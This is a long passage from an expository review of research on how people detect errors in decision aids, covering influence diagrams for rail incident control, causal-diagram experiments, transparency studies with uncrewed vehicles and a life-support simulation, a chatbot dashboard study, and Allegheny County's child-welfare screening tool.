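| No node for drivers | Always divert | 43 minutes |
| Node for drivers, with an arrow to the delay only | Always hold | 40 minutes |
| Node for drivers, with arrows to the delay and the decision | Divert if a driver is available, otherwise hold | 31 minutes |

Without the node, the model predicts a delay of 25 minutes for every diversion. Adding the node corrects the prediction, but most of the benefit comes from the arrow to the decision, which represents checking the staff roster before choosing. A designer can see from this arrow that the controller's screen should show the roster.

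A controller who remembers a train stranded for lack of a driver might notice that the diagram omits drivers by following the arrows into the delay. They would find clearance time and congestion there, but nothing about drivers. A controller who saw only the recommendation would have to guess which factors the model included. However, the diagram doesn't mark what is missing, so it looks complete to a controller who has never encountered the problem.

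A list of feature weights, such as 0.5 for clearance time and 0.3 for congestion, shows a controller how strongly each feature moves the score. It doesn't show whether a feature affects the delay directly or through something else, or whether the controller will know its value before choosing. The arrows of an influence diagram show both, but not the strength or form of an effect. For instance, they don't show that congestion on the diversion delays only the diverted trains. In the earlier three-cue example, a diagram could show that the model omits C, but not how much weight C deserves.

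Causal diagrams have the same limitation. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) shows that two sets of equations can differ greatly in their details but have identical diagrams. In a causal diagram, every node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside may change Y if everything else stays fixed. In an influence diagram, the arrows between chance nodes need not be causal.

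A causal diagram also has no decision node and lists no options. It may show that exercise affects body weight, but readers have to work out whether a particular walk is long enough to matter. The experiments described below used causal diagrams, so they are only indirect evidence about influence diagrams.

### Designing displays for rail incident control

Researchers at the University of Birmingham observed work in rail incident control centres to learn about the problems staff faced and the information they had. From these observations, the researchers worked out decision rules, drew them as influence diagrams, and used the diagrams to design displays. In 2014 they presented the method as a complement to ecological interface design, which builds displays around the physical and practical limits of the system being controlled. The diagrams add the decisions that staff have to make.

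The abstract of their paper reports no test of operators' performance. The work shows that designers can use influence diagrams to develop a display from observation, but it doesn't show that controllers made better decisions with that display.

The method shares a weakness with the Navy algorithm that copied experts' threat ratings. If controllers habitually forget about drivers, rules based on watching the controllers will omit drivers too. A designer who then uses the diagram to decide what to display will leave the roster off the screen, making the omission harder to notice. A sensible check would be to compare the diagram with records of incidents that went badly, since those records may mention causes that staff overlooked at the time.

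### Correct diagrams and worse decisions

There are reasons to expect causal information to help people. In one experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people judged the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. People often neglect how rare the disease is in this problem, but they did so less when the problem mentioned benign cysts as a cause of false positives, which gave them a way to make sense of the numbers.

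Studies of everyday decisions have had less encouraging results. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which people advised a fictional character. The first, with 1,718 participants in the analysis, asked how a new student named Jane could avoid gaining weight at college. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct. Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw a short text or a diagram based on current guidance about body weight. The second experiment asked how a man with type 2 diabetes could keep his condition under control on an evening out. The third repeated both questions with new participants.

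| Question and participants | Correct with no added information | Correct with a causal diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, first experiment | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, no personal experience | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, no personal experience, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, participants with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |

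The diagram made people worse at the familiar question and better at the unfamiliar one, and both effects appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiments. Text did about as much harm as the diagram on the weight question. The last row is far weaker evidence because it covers 23 people and the fall in their accuracy was not significant (p = 0.69).

Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and, among people without diabetes, rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question. In this respect the diagrams were less harmful than the production-planning tools, which made people more confident than their results justified.

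In the fourth experiment, causal information reduced accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not participants had investing experience. On a new question about diabetes, people without the disease did no better with causal information overall, and their gain with the diagram alone was not significant. All seven participants with diabetes who saw only the question answered correctly, compared with five of the twelve who also saw causal information. Zheng and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

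Participants could use causal information when they had no prior knowledge of the subject. They answered about 80% of questions correctly when the subject was invented, such as robots that make music when they see certain colours. The invented questions may have been easier, so this result does not prove that familiarity caused the trouble with other subjects. The stronger evidence is that people did better on the same weight and savings questions without the added information.

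### Why a correct diagram can mislead someone who already knows the subject

The diagram reduced correct answers to the weight question by 8.7 percentage points, and the wrong answers suggest one explanation. The weekend walk gained 5.4 points and avoiding friends gained 3.5. Both options correspond to something in the diagram, which included physical activity as a cause of body weight and social influences as a more distant one. But the walk fell short of the recommended amount of activity. A participant who already knew that diet was the best answer might have seen from the diagram that exercise matters too and given the walk too much credit.

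This resembles the error of counting a cue twice. People who know about weight management have already allowed for exercise in their first judgement. When they see an arrow for exercise, they may treat it as a new reason to choose the walk. The arrow had a plus or minus sign but did not show how strong the effect was, so the diagram did not help them see that the diet would do more.

Zheng and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that experienced people ignored the diagram. If they had, they should have done as well as people who never saw it and spent less time on the question, but they did neither. The researchers think people struggle to combine the diagram with what they already believe. They don't think expertise itself is the problem, because people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge did better on the savings question. It is therefore more accurate to call the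 experienced participants familiar with the topic than knowledgeable about it. Most people have opinions about dieting, for example, and many of those opinions have never been tested. Railway controllers see every week whether their beliefs about delays are right, so they might combine a diagram with their knowledge more successfully than these participants did.

In a later study, *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about health and savings and had them explain their answers. Accuracy was 61.6% with no added information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Without added information, people who relied on prior knowledge, their own experience or how practical an option was tended to do well. With a diagram, those kinds of reasoning no longer predicted success. In the text condition, people whose beliefs partly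 matched the information did worse, while those whose beliefs did not match at all did better. Partial agreement may be the hardest case because readers must work out which parts to keep. These are correlations from an exploratory study, and the researchers did not check whether the participants' beliefs were true.

Some of the answers scored as wrong are also open to dispute. One participant rejected a healthy diet because it is the hardest thing to keep up every day, which is a reasonable concern because the question did not state how likely the person was to stick to a diet. Hullman, Kale and Hartline ask whether participants had enough information to identify the best choice. By that standard, such an answer is weak evidence of bad reasoning. These disputable answers don't explain away the harm, however, because the researchers scored everyone the same way and assigned the diagrams at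 random.

### Simpler diagrams and the cost of simplifying

Complete diagrams can become very large. A British government map of the causes of obesity has more than 100 nodes. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, therefore compared a complex diagram with simple ones that contained only the causal path relevant to each question. Their second experiment covered 12 topics in health, finance, society and personal life. Averaging the paper's accuracy figures equally across topics gives 57% with no diagram, 68% with a simple one and 59% with a complex one. On the topic of reducing one's carbon footprint, the simple diagram raised accuracy from 24% to 59%. Simple diagrams did slightly worse than no diagram on three topics, two of them about saving money.

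Another experiment in *Less is more* added a few extra nodes to the simple diagrams, and the researchers concluded that this was harmful. The effect varied by topic. Accuracy fell from 64% to 48% on choosing a college and from 65% to 53% on carbon footprints, but it rose from 75% to 83% on saving money and hardly changed on several other topics.

These results point to a problem with using diagrams to expose a faulty model. The researchers could draw a simple diagram only because they already knew the correct answer and could pick the path that led to it. A decision aid would have to choose the path using its own model. On the railway line, an aid without a node for drivers would show that diverting avoids the blockage and that congestion is low. The diagram would be simple and accurate, but it would make the bad recommendation more persuasive. In Horvitz and Barry's work, showing the smallest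 set of readings that supports the model's choice had the same drawback.

Operators need the full diagram to check for omissions but a short one to decide quickly. A possible compromise is to show the full diagram and highlight the relevant path. When Kleinberg and Marsh tried this, people did about as well as with the simple diagram. An operator could still check the other paths when something seemed wrong. Letting people choose their own level of detail seems less promising, because participants in the final experiment who sought the most complex information, or believed they needed none, performed worse.

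### Whether people notice a missing cause

The closest evidence on missing nodes comes from *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, 2022). The researchers first asked people to name the causes of everyday phenomena such as grey hair. They then drew a diagram for each phenomenon, a version without the cause people named most often (ageing, for grey hair), and a version without the cause they named least often (illness). In the main experiment, 150 new participants rated the diagrams from 0 to 6.

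| Diagram | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
| Missing the most expected cause | 3.95 |
| Complete | 4.27 |
| Missing the least expected cause | 4.50 |

People trusted a diagram less than the complete version when it lacked a cause they expected, and more when it lacked a cause they did not expect. Both differences were significant but small. In a second experiment, removing single steps from within a chain of causes, such as one stage in the build-up to an earthquake, did not significantly change trust. Participants most often explained these gaps by saying that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step.

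This pattern is worrying for operators because the omissions that reduce trust are the ones people already know about and might have allowed for anyway. Unexpected omissions are more dangerous, and they can make the diagram look better. However, the experiment measured only ratings, which participants gave without being asked to look for gaps first. A controller explicitly asked to find what is missing might do better.

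### Choosing between models that may be wrong

Another way to find a fault is to compare the diagram with data. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) tested how well 414 participants did this in a laboratory at the University of Zurich. In each round, two advisers recommended different investments. Each adviser had a model linking the investment, the payoff and two coloured counters, and participants saw it as a diagram with a description in words. In 14 rounds, one model was right and the other had the two counters swapped. Participants could open 18 charts, but nobody told them which would be useful. Each chart showed how strongly two of the variables were related, either overall or with a third held constant.

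The average participant followed the right model in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with 7 expected from guessing. From the pattern of choices, Ambuehl and Thysen estimated that nearly three in five participants could detect every kind of error in the experiment, apart from occasional lapses. Another 24% detected only some kinds, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data.

The errors that some participants missed were mostly those that can be detected only by holding a third variable constant. Suppose a railway diagram shows that the type of fault affects delay only through the clearance time. Among incidents that took equally long to clear, the type of fault should then make no difference to the delay. If signal failures cause longer delays than broken-down trains even when both take 40 minutes to clear, the diagram is missing an arrow from fault type to delay. An arrow that wrongly connects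 two unrelated things is easier to spot, and some participants detected only errors of that sort.

Tripling the stakes did not make participants more accurate. In their analysis, Ambuehl and Thysen interpret this as a sign of limited ability rather than limited motivation, although their introduction states the reverse. The analysis is more convincing, since people who only lacked motivation should have tried harder for more money. But motivation matters in other settings. In online pilot experiments, more than 80% of participants did not open a single chart.

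Participants who could not identify the right model tended either to guess or to choose cautiously. About 18% of all participants protected themselves against the worst outcome, and only about 4% followed the model with the highest predicted payoff. When the researchers withheld the diagrams and data, choices depended heavily on how the screen presented the payoffs. About a third of choices went to the option with the highest predicted payoff when the screen listed each model's prediction, but less than a tenth did when it listed what participants would receive from each choice if its model was right and if it was wrong. An aid could present its advice in the second way, for example by stating that diverting will add 25 minutes if its assumptions hold and 70 if they don't, but only for assumptions that its designers knew might fail.

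In each of four further rounds, participants saw two wrong models. They usually followed the one that contradicted fewer of the charts, which was not always the one with the better advice. In one of these rounds, the best investment was about 78 francs. One model recommended 8 francs and conflicted with the data in 6 places, while the other recommended 36 and conflicted in 14. About 59% of participants followed the first. An operator who counts faulty arrows may reject the more useful model, because one wrong arrow can matter more than several others combined.

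The experiment did not test a missing node, since every model contained the same four variables. Data can sometimes reveal a missing node. If storms both slow the clearance work and cause congestion on the diversion, clearance times and congestion will rise together in the records. A diagram with no path between them would then be visibly wrong, even though storms are not on it. If driver availability affected delays but was unrelated to the other variables, omitting it would produce no such pattern. It would only make delays harder to predict, as ordinary chance does. Operators also have less help than the participants in Zurich, who had a rival model for comparison and charts free of sampling error.

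### Diagrams for designers and diagrams for operators

No published test appears to have compared working operators' decisions with and without an influence diagram of their aid's model. The Birmingham team worked with real control centres but did not report any measure of performance, while the experiments measured performance among members of the public and students. There is little research in general on the consequences of a wrong model. Ambuehl and colleagues note that economists have studied the question mostly in theory, and that cognitive scientists have focused on how people learn the true structure.

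On this evidence, influence diagrams are easier to recommend for designing an aid than for display during an incident. Designers can show the full diagram to many staff, without time pressure, and ask them what is missing. If each controller independently has a 20% chance of noticing that the driver node is missing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will notice, compared with 20% for a single controller on duty while trains wait. The advantage is smaller if all ten had the same training and tend to miss the same things. Asking each of them to list the causes of delay before seeing the diagram would probably help, because seeing it first could limit the causes they consider.

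The case for giving operators influence diagrams assumes that professionals will read them more critically than the participants in these experiments did, which is untested. A fair test would give controllers a diagram that lacks an important node and count how often they reject the resulting bad advice. It would also have to include cases where the model is right, because the weight question showed that a correct diagram can do harm. If each controller judged one case and the diagram raised the rate of catching bad advice from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 controllers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A single control centre may not employ that many, so they would have to recruit from several centres or give each controller several cases.

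## Withheld information on request in uncrewed-vehicle and life-support simulations

Letting operators open hidden details on request is another way to combine a simple display with a full account of the model. Designers don't have to predict what each operator will need, and a badly chosen default does less harm if operators can bring up the missing cue with a click.

Withholding details until operators request them may not work well, because the simple display may give operators no reason to open the details when the aid's advice is bad. A cue that would expose bad advice helps only if they see it then, so knowing when to open the details matters more than opening them often. Suppose an operator catches 80% of an aid's errors with the details open and 20% with them closed. An operator who opens them in a random 36% of cases will catch 42% of the errors. Now suppose the aid is wrong in 10%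 of cases, and the operator opens the details in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. This operator also opens them in 36% of all cases, but catches 74% of the errors.

### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use an aid better when they choose how much of its reasoning to see. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and lower scores were better. The importance of each score varied between missions. Symbols on a map, such as one for rain, changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its path.

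The aid recommended one vehicle and was right in 80% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant symbol or miscalculated its effect. It also made some errors that were too small to change its recommendation, so participants who spotted an error could not assume the recommendation was wrong.

The low-transparency display showed only how the aid weighted the three scores. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each score, with bar charts of its calculations. If the aid had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. Both versions kept the map, the original scores and the weights on the screen, so the low-transparency display left out only the aid's working.

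Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency and 50 with high transparency, in random order, and chose the level for another 50. Before each mission, they studied the map and the weights for six seconds, without seeing the vehicles' scores or the aid's advice, and rated the mission's difficulty. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide, and learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right.

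When they had the choice, participants asked for high transparency in 39% of missions. Twelve people never asked and four always did. On average, participants rated the difficulty of missions where they asked at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Having more of their bonus at stake made no significant difference to how often they asked.

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Participant's choice |
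| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | 72% | 67% | 69% |
| Bias towards agreeing (more negative is stronger) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

The estimates in the middle row come from the other two rows. The bias score is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of right advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With high transparency, z(H) is 1.41 and c is −0.48, so z(F) is 0.96 − 1.41 = −0.45. F is therefore about 33%, so people rejected about 67% of the wrong advice. These estimates are approximate because they use averages, but the same method comes within three percentage points of the published rates in a similar experiment described below.

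Participants accepted significantly more right advice with high transparency or a choice than with low transparency. They rejected the most wrong advice with low transparency, when they saw the least of the aid's reasoning, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.09). Each person received only ten wrong recommendations per condition, so a gap of five percentage points is half a decision per person. The conditions did not differ significantly in how well people told right advice from wrong or in how quickly they made correct decisions. Participants reported a higher workload after the block with a choice than after the block without one (p = 0.02), even though the block with a choice had half as many missions.

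This experiment could not show whether suspicion about a recommendation leads people to ask for the withheld information, because participants chose the display before they saw any advice. They could, however, ask because a mission looked hard.

The second experiment removed that obstacle. Its 88 participants saw the advice from the start of each mission and could open the extra information at any time in the 30 seconds allowed. They did so in 43% of missions, hardly more often than before. Twenty-one people never opened it and 12 always did. People accepted more correct advice with high transparency or a choice than with low transparency, but the amount of wrong advice they rejected again didn't differ significantly. They made correct decisions faster with high transparency than with low, and their speed with a choice didn't differ significantly from either. Workload ratings, now taken after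 every mission, didn't clearly differ (p = 0.050).

Letting participants choose whether to see the information therefore brought no measurable improvement over always showing it, though it may still be an efficient compromise. In the first experiment, participants got about three of the four percentage points of improvement when the advice was right, while opening the information in 39% of missions. In the second, they got about half of the improvement while opening it in 43%. These differences are small enough to be partly chance.

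The experiments were also unlikely to reveal the main benefit of on-request access, which is a less cluttered screen that is easier to use. Participants in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask for information, so the researchers designed the high-transparency display to avoid clutter and delays. Hiding the information therefore could not make the screen much easier to use. In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, some people could ask for information, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could ask did so in 68% of trials and decided faster than the others, with similar accuracy.

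More fundamentally, the information did little to help people spot bad advice even when it was always visible. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. High transparency made people faster, reduced their workload and helped them tell right advice from wrong overall. This improvement came from accepting more right advice; people did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and changing how they open the information could not be expected to fix that.

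### Reasons, confidence ratings and recommendations

Two companion studies help show which information is worth offering. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) compared showing the reasons for an aid's advice with showing the aid's confidence in it. Their 131 participants each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time, half with low transparency and half with high. About half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that it was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident.

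Without confidence ratings, the fuller reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91% and cut the time for correct decisions from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. Rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. Confidence ratings had no significant overall effect on any outcome, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

Participants did use the ratings, however. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published rates and the aid's accuracy at each confidence level.

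| Transparency and the aid's confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if they always followed the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Low, highly confident | 89% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
| High, somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
| High, highly confident | 93% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

A high confidence rating made people more likely to agree with the aid, whether or not it was right. When transparency was low, they would have done better to accept every recommendation with a high rating and save their effort for the rest. A rating might therefore be more useful with a simple rule for acting on it than on its own.

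That rule would depend on the ratings staying accurate, which is hard to guarantee when a model is misspecified. If the model omits weak bridges, the aid's confidence rating won't drop for a route that crosses one. The reasons for its advice at least give an operator something to compare with the map. In these experiments, the overlooked symbol was on the map and missing from the chart, so the omission was about as visible as it could be, but participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

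Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the aid's information from its recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They gave 142 students no extra information, the aid's final scores for each vehicle, or those scores with the calculations behind them. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. They chose the better vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without.

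Among people who received a recommendation, those who also had extra information were right in 91% of missions, about five points more than those without it. Without a recommendation, the information made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information helped only alongside a recommendation, but the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), so it may help about equally in both situations.

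Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with both the scores and the calculations. Workload was also lower with the calculations than with the scores alone. Gegoff and colleagues attribute these improvements to the simple symbols in the fuller display. Another likely reason is that people who saw only a total had to redo the sum to check it. Hiding the calculations behind a button can therefore make the advice harder to check, even if the screen looks simpler.

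After each mission, participants with extra information also judged whether it was accurate. They answered correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a significant but tiny difference. About a third of the missions contained an error, so even if every incorrect answer was a missed error, people caught roughly four in five. That is somewhat better than in the confidence experiment, where participants rejected 72% or 73% of wrong advice, but the comparison is loose because participants here had up to 60 seconds instead of 25. It would still be worth testing whether a direct question about the information prompts better checking than a button that reveals it.

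### Checking a diagnosis in a life-support system

In the vehicle experiments, the facts needed to check the aid were always on the screen, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, hid them until participants asked for them. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and they had to find the cause and send the right repair order. To see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of past values, they had to click on it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds.

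In the first experiment, the researchers divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault alone. The other three had an aid that named the fault, and in two of these groups it also listed the actions to take or carried them out once the participant agreed. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

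To measure incomplete checking, Manzey and colleagues identified the steps needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings, and the next hardest required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two test actions, such as adjusting the system to see how it responded. A participant's score was the share of those steps completed between the alarm and the first repair order, so someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%.

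When the aid was right, participants completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. That figure stayed steady over time, but participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They checked complex faults less fully than simple ones (91.1% versus 97.6%). The group whose aid carried out the repairs completed the fewest steps on complex faults, mostly because its members skipped the test actions.

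A high average score can hide many incomplete checks. If every diagnosis requires three readings and an operator never skips more than one, a score of 92% means the operator skips a reading in 24% of diagnoses.

When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of its 42 users followed it, with no significant difference among the three versions of the aid. Of the 14 people working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Fisher's exact test on these numbers gives p = 0.02. Unlike the Mars-landing experiment, this comparison provides evidence that people using an aid made a mistake they would probably have avoided without one.

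People using the aid still did better overall than people working alone, correctly diagnosing about 98% of the 19 faults compared with about 91%. They diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly and were right 57% of the time on the one fault in the last group that the aid misdiagnosed. If they continued to follow 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about more than one fault in five before they did better without it.

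### Opening the right reading and missing what it showed

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven didn't check it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something looked wrong and they stopped to think. People who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants looked at the readings without taking them in, which the researchers call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

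They investigated this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as participants accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and they had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings showed. Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis, six of them without checking everything necessary. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only the fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

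This supports the explanation, though the evidence comes from very few people. The questions also came after the decision, so some participants may have noticed the low flow, explained it away and then misremembered it. In either case, opening the reading did not prevent the error.

The original doubt about on-request access was that people wouldn't ask for information unless they suspected something. Here they were told to check every time, and mostly they did. Suspicion mattered later, when they had to notice that a reading was out of place. A display might help by showing the actual value next to the value expected if the diagnosis is correct, for instance "expected: normal; actual: low". This would suit an aid that has drawn the wrong conclusion from good data, but it would not help with a cue that the model omits, because the aid would have no expected value to show.

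The second experiment also tested the effect of having seen the aid fail before. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), although Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a borderline p of 0.049. Participants who had seen the early failure also completed more of the necessary checks before the final wrong diagnosis, 97.4% against 92.0% in the longer sessions. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Letting operators experience failures during training is a promising addition to on-request access and requires no change to the display.

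Neither experiment included a group whose readings were always visible, so the experiments cannot show whether hiding the readings caused any of the errors. A permanent display might have helped people who skipped a reading, but it is less clear that it would have helped those who opened the right reading and missed what it showed.

### Results from other fields and from a chatbot

The wider evidence on showing people an aid's reasoning is somewhat more favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields such as defence, aviation and nuclear power, and found that more transparency tended to improve performance. Only two experiments reported a higher workload. In three experiments where people had to accept or reject an aid's proposals, transparency improved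 both the acceptance of right proposals and the rejection of wrong ones.

The improvement in rejecting wrong proposals conflicts with the later vehicle experiments. The review doesn't resolve the conflict because its source papers reported their statistics too unevenly to combine. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The pooled analysis of the six vehicle experiments covers only one task from one research group, but it separates right advice from wrong more precisely. It is therefore the better guide to similar two-option choices. The review gives some reason to hope that transparency helps people catch errors in other kinds of work.

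The review also includes experiments with licensed nuclear operators that bear on where requested information should appear. Operators responded faster and reported a lower workload when information about the automation appeared beside the plant components it concerned. With separate displays, they detected fewer problems in the plant and made fewer checks, but the displays may not be the only cause, because this setup also involved a different, plant-wide kind of automation. Still, it would be sensible for a button to open details next to the relevant item, where they don't draw the operator's attention away from the process.

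A chatbot is a more extreme form of on-request access because it shows almost nothing until someone asks a question. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters. The 134 participants, managers in manufacturing and related industries, used one or the other for three decisions based on the same factory data. The chatbot reduced perceived workload overall and made the less demanding tasks quicker, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither design was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions.

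The tasks always came in order of increasing complexity, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to that pattern. Another 100 people entered the main study but withdrew or were excluded before the final analysis, which could have made the two groups less comparable. The chatbot used GPT-4o, and newer models might answer complex questions better.

Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a visual overview and evidence that users can verify. The overview matters most for cues that nobody thinks to request. The study's participants had a set task, so they knew roughly what to look for. At work, a manager who asks a chatbot which machine to service first may never ask whether a sensor has stopped sending data, but might notice a gap in a chart. The study did not test this. It also measured only how willing people said they were to rely on each design, so it doesn't show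 how often a chatbot's users would act on a wrong answer.

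## Child-welfare screeners who could see what the risk score left out

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, talk to the person reporting a concern about a child and can open the county's records on the family. They also have a decision aid, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses many of those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county's Department of Human Services introduced the tool in August 2016 and still uses it, according to the department's undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A software fault made some scores wrong in the tool's early months, which later let researchers study how screeners had responded to the wrong scores in real cases.

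### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse. The county decides whether to investigate reports of other risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool supports that decision. Such reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 received in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A report typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. The screener takes the caller's account, looks through the records, generates the score and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides whether to send the case for investigation.

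The first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, used more than 100 facts about each child, drawn from a data system that links 21 sources, including child-protection, jail and mental-health records. One model estimated the chance that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance of a further report within two years if it did not. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score across both models and all the children.

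Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give the example of an older child who scores 12 for placement and 15 for a further report, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screen shows 15, the highest of the four scores. The screener can't tell that this is the score for a further report, or that the same child's placement score is only 12. A high score for further reports could simply reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue. Allegheny County DHS (2024) explains that the county dropped the further-report model from the tool's second version, which predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

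Even when the software works properly, the score is a rough guide. When comparing a child whom a court later removed from home with one whom it did not, the first version gave the removed child the higher score about 70% of the time, and the second does so about 76% of the time. Screeners therefore need to spot ordinary prediction errors as well as software faults.

The first version also deliberately left out the allegation itself. The county thought that the algorithm was best at assessing longer-term risk and that the screener could weigh the current allegation alongside that risk. Screeners asked for the allegation to be added to the model, and the county agreed because adding it increased screeners' confidence in the score.

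That change may have made the score better, but it also made the screener's job less clear. A screener using the first version had good reason to treat a worrying allegation as new information, but the second version's score already reflects the allegation, so a screener who adjusts for it again may count it twice. In the three-cue example, adding C to a prediction that already contained it did as much harm as leaving it out. The second version also gained birth records and lost public-benefit records and most of the behavioural-health data, so a screener who learned in 2016 what the score left out would have been wrong about it by 2019.

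### Rules for overriding the score

The county did not want the score to dictate decisions, but it did make some decisions harder to take than others.

| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | Placement score of 18 or more: the screen shows "mandatory screen-in" | Top score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under: investigation is the default |
| Low risk | No rule at first | Top score below 11 and every child aged 12 or over: the tool recommends no investigation |
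| Override | Needs a supervisor's approval | Supervisor can override the high-risk default with written reasons |

Referrals labeled "mandatory" were not always investigated. According to the county's figures for the first version, staff sent only 61% of them for investigation. They also sent nearly a third of the referrals with low scores.

| Score category | Sent for investigation | Investigated cases accepted for services |
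| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |

The investigators could not see the scores, so the last column is a fairly independent check. More than a third of the low-scoring cases that screeners chose to investigate led to services, which suggests that the screeners had noticed something the score missed. This isn't proof, because nobody investigated the other 69% of low-scoring referrals. If 35% of those families would also have been accepted for services, the screeners' choices among low-scoring referrals were no better than random selection.

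Overrides in the other direction are just as hard to judge. The county says that many of the high-scoring children whom staff did not refer for investigation were older, with allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to the staff. Hospital data confirmed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The screeners may have given the allegation too much weight and the history too little. But an investigation may also be the wrong response to a teenager at risk of self-harm, and the county itself was considering other kinds of support. Because the score estimates a risk and the screener decides whether an investigation is the right response to it, they can disagree without either being wrong.

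### A fault that hid family histories

The software fault provides a better test because researchers can compare the wrong score with a corrected one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier cases might appear to have none. The county's account of its technical problems describes software that searched the finalised data tables while the relevant data were still in temporary ones. That would produce such false zeros, although the county doesn't link it to the fault in the study.

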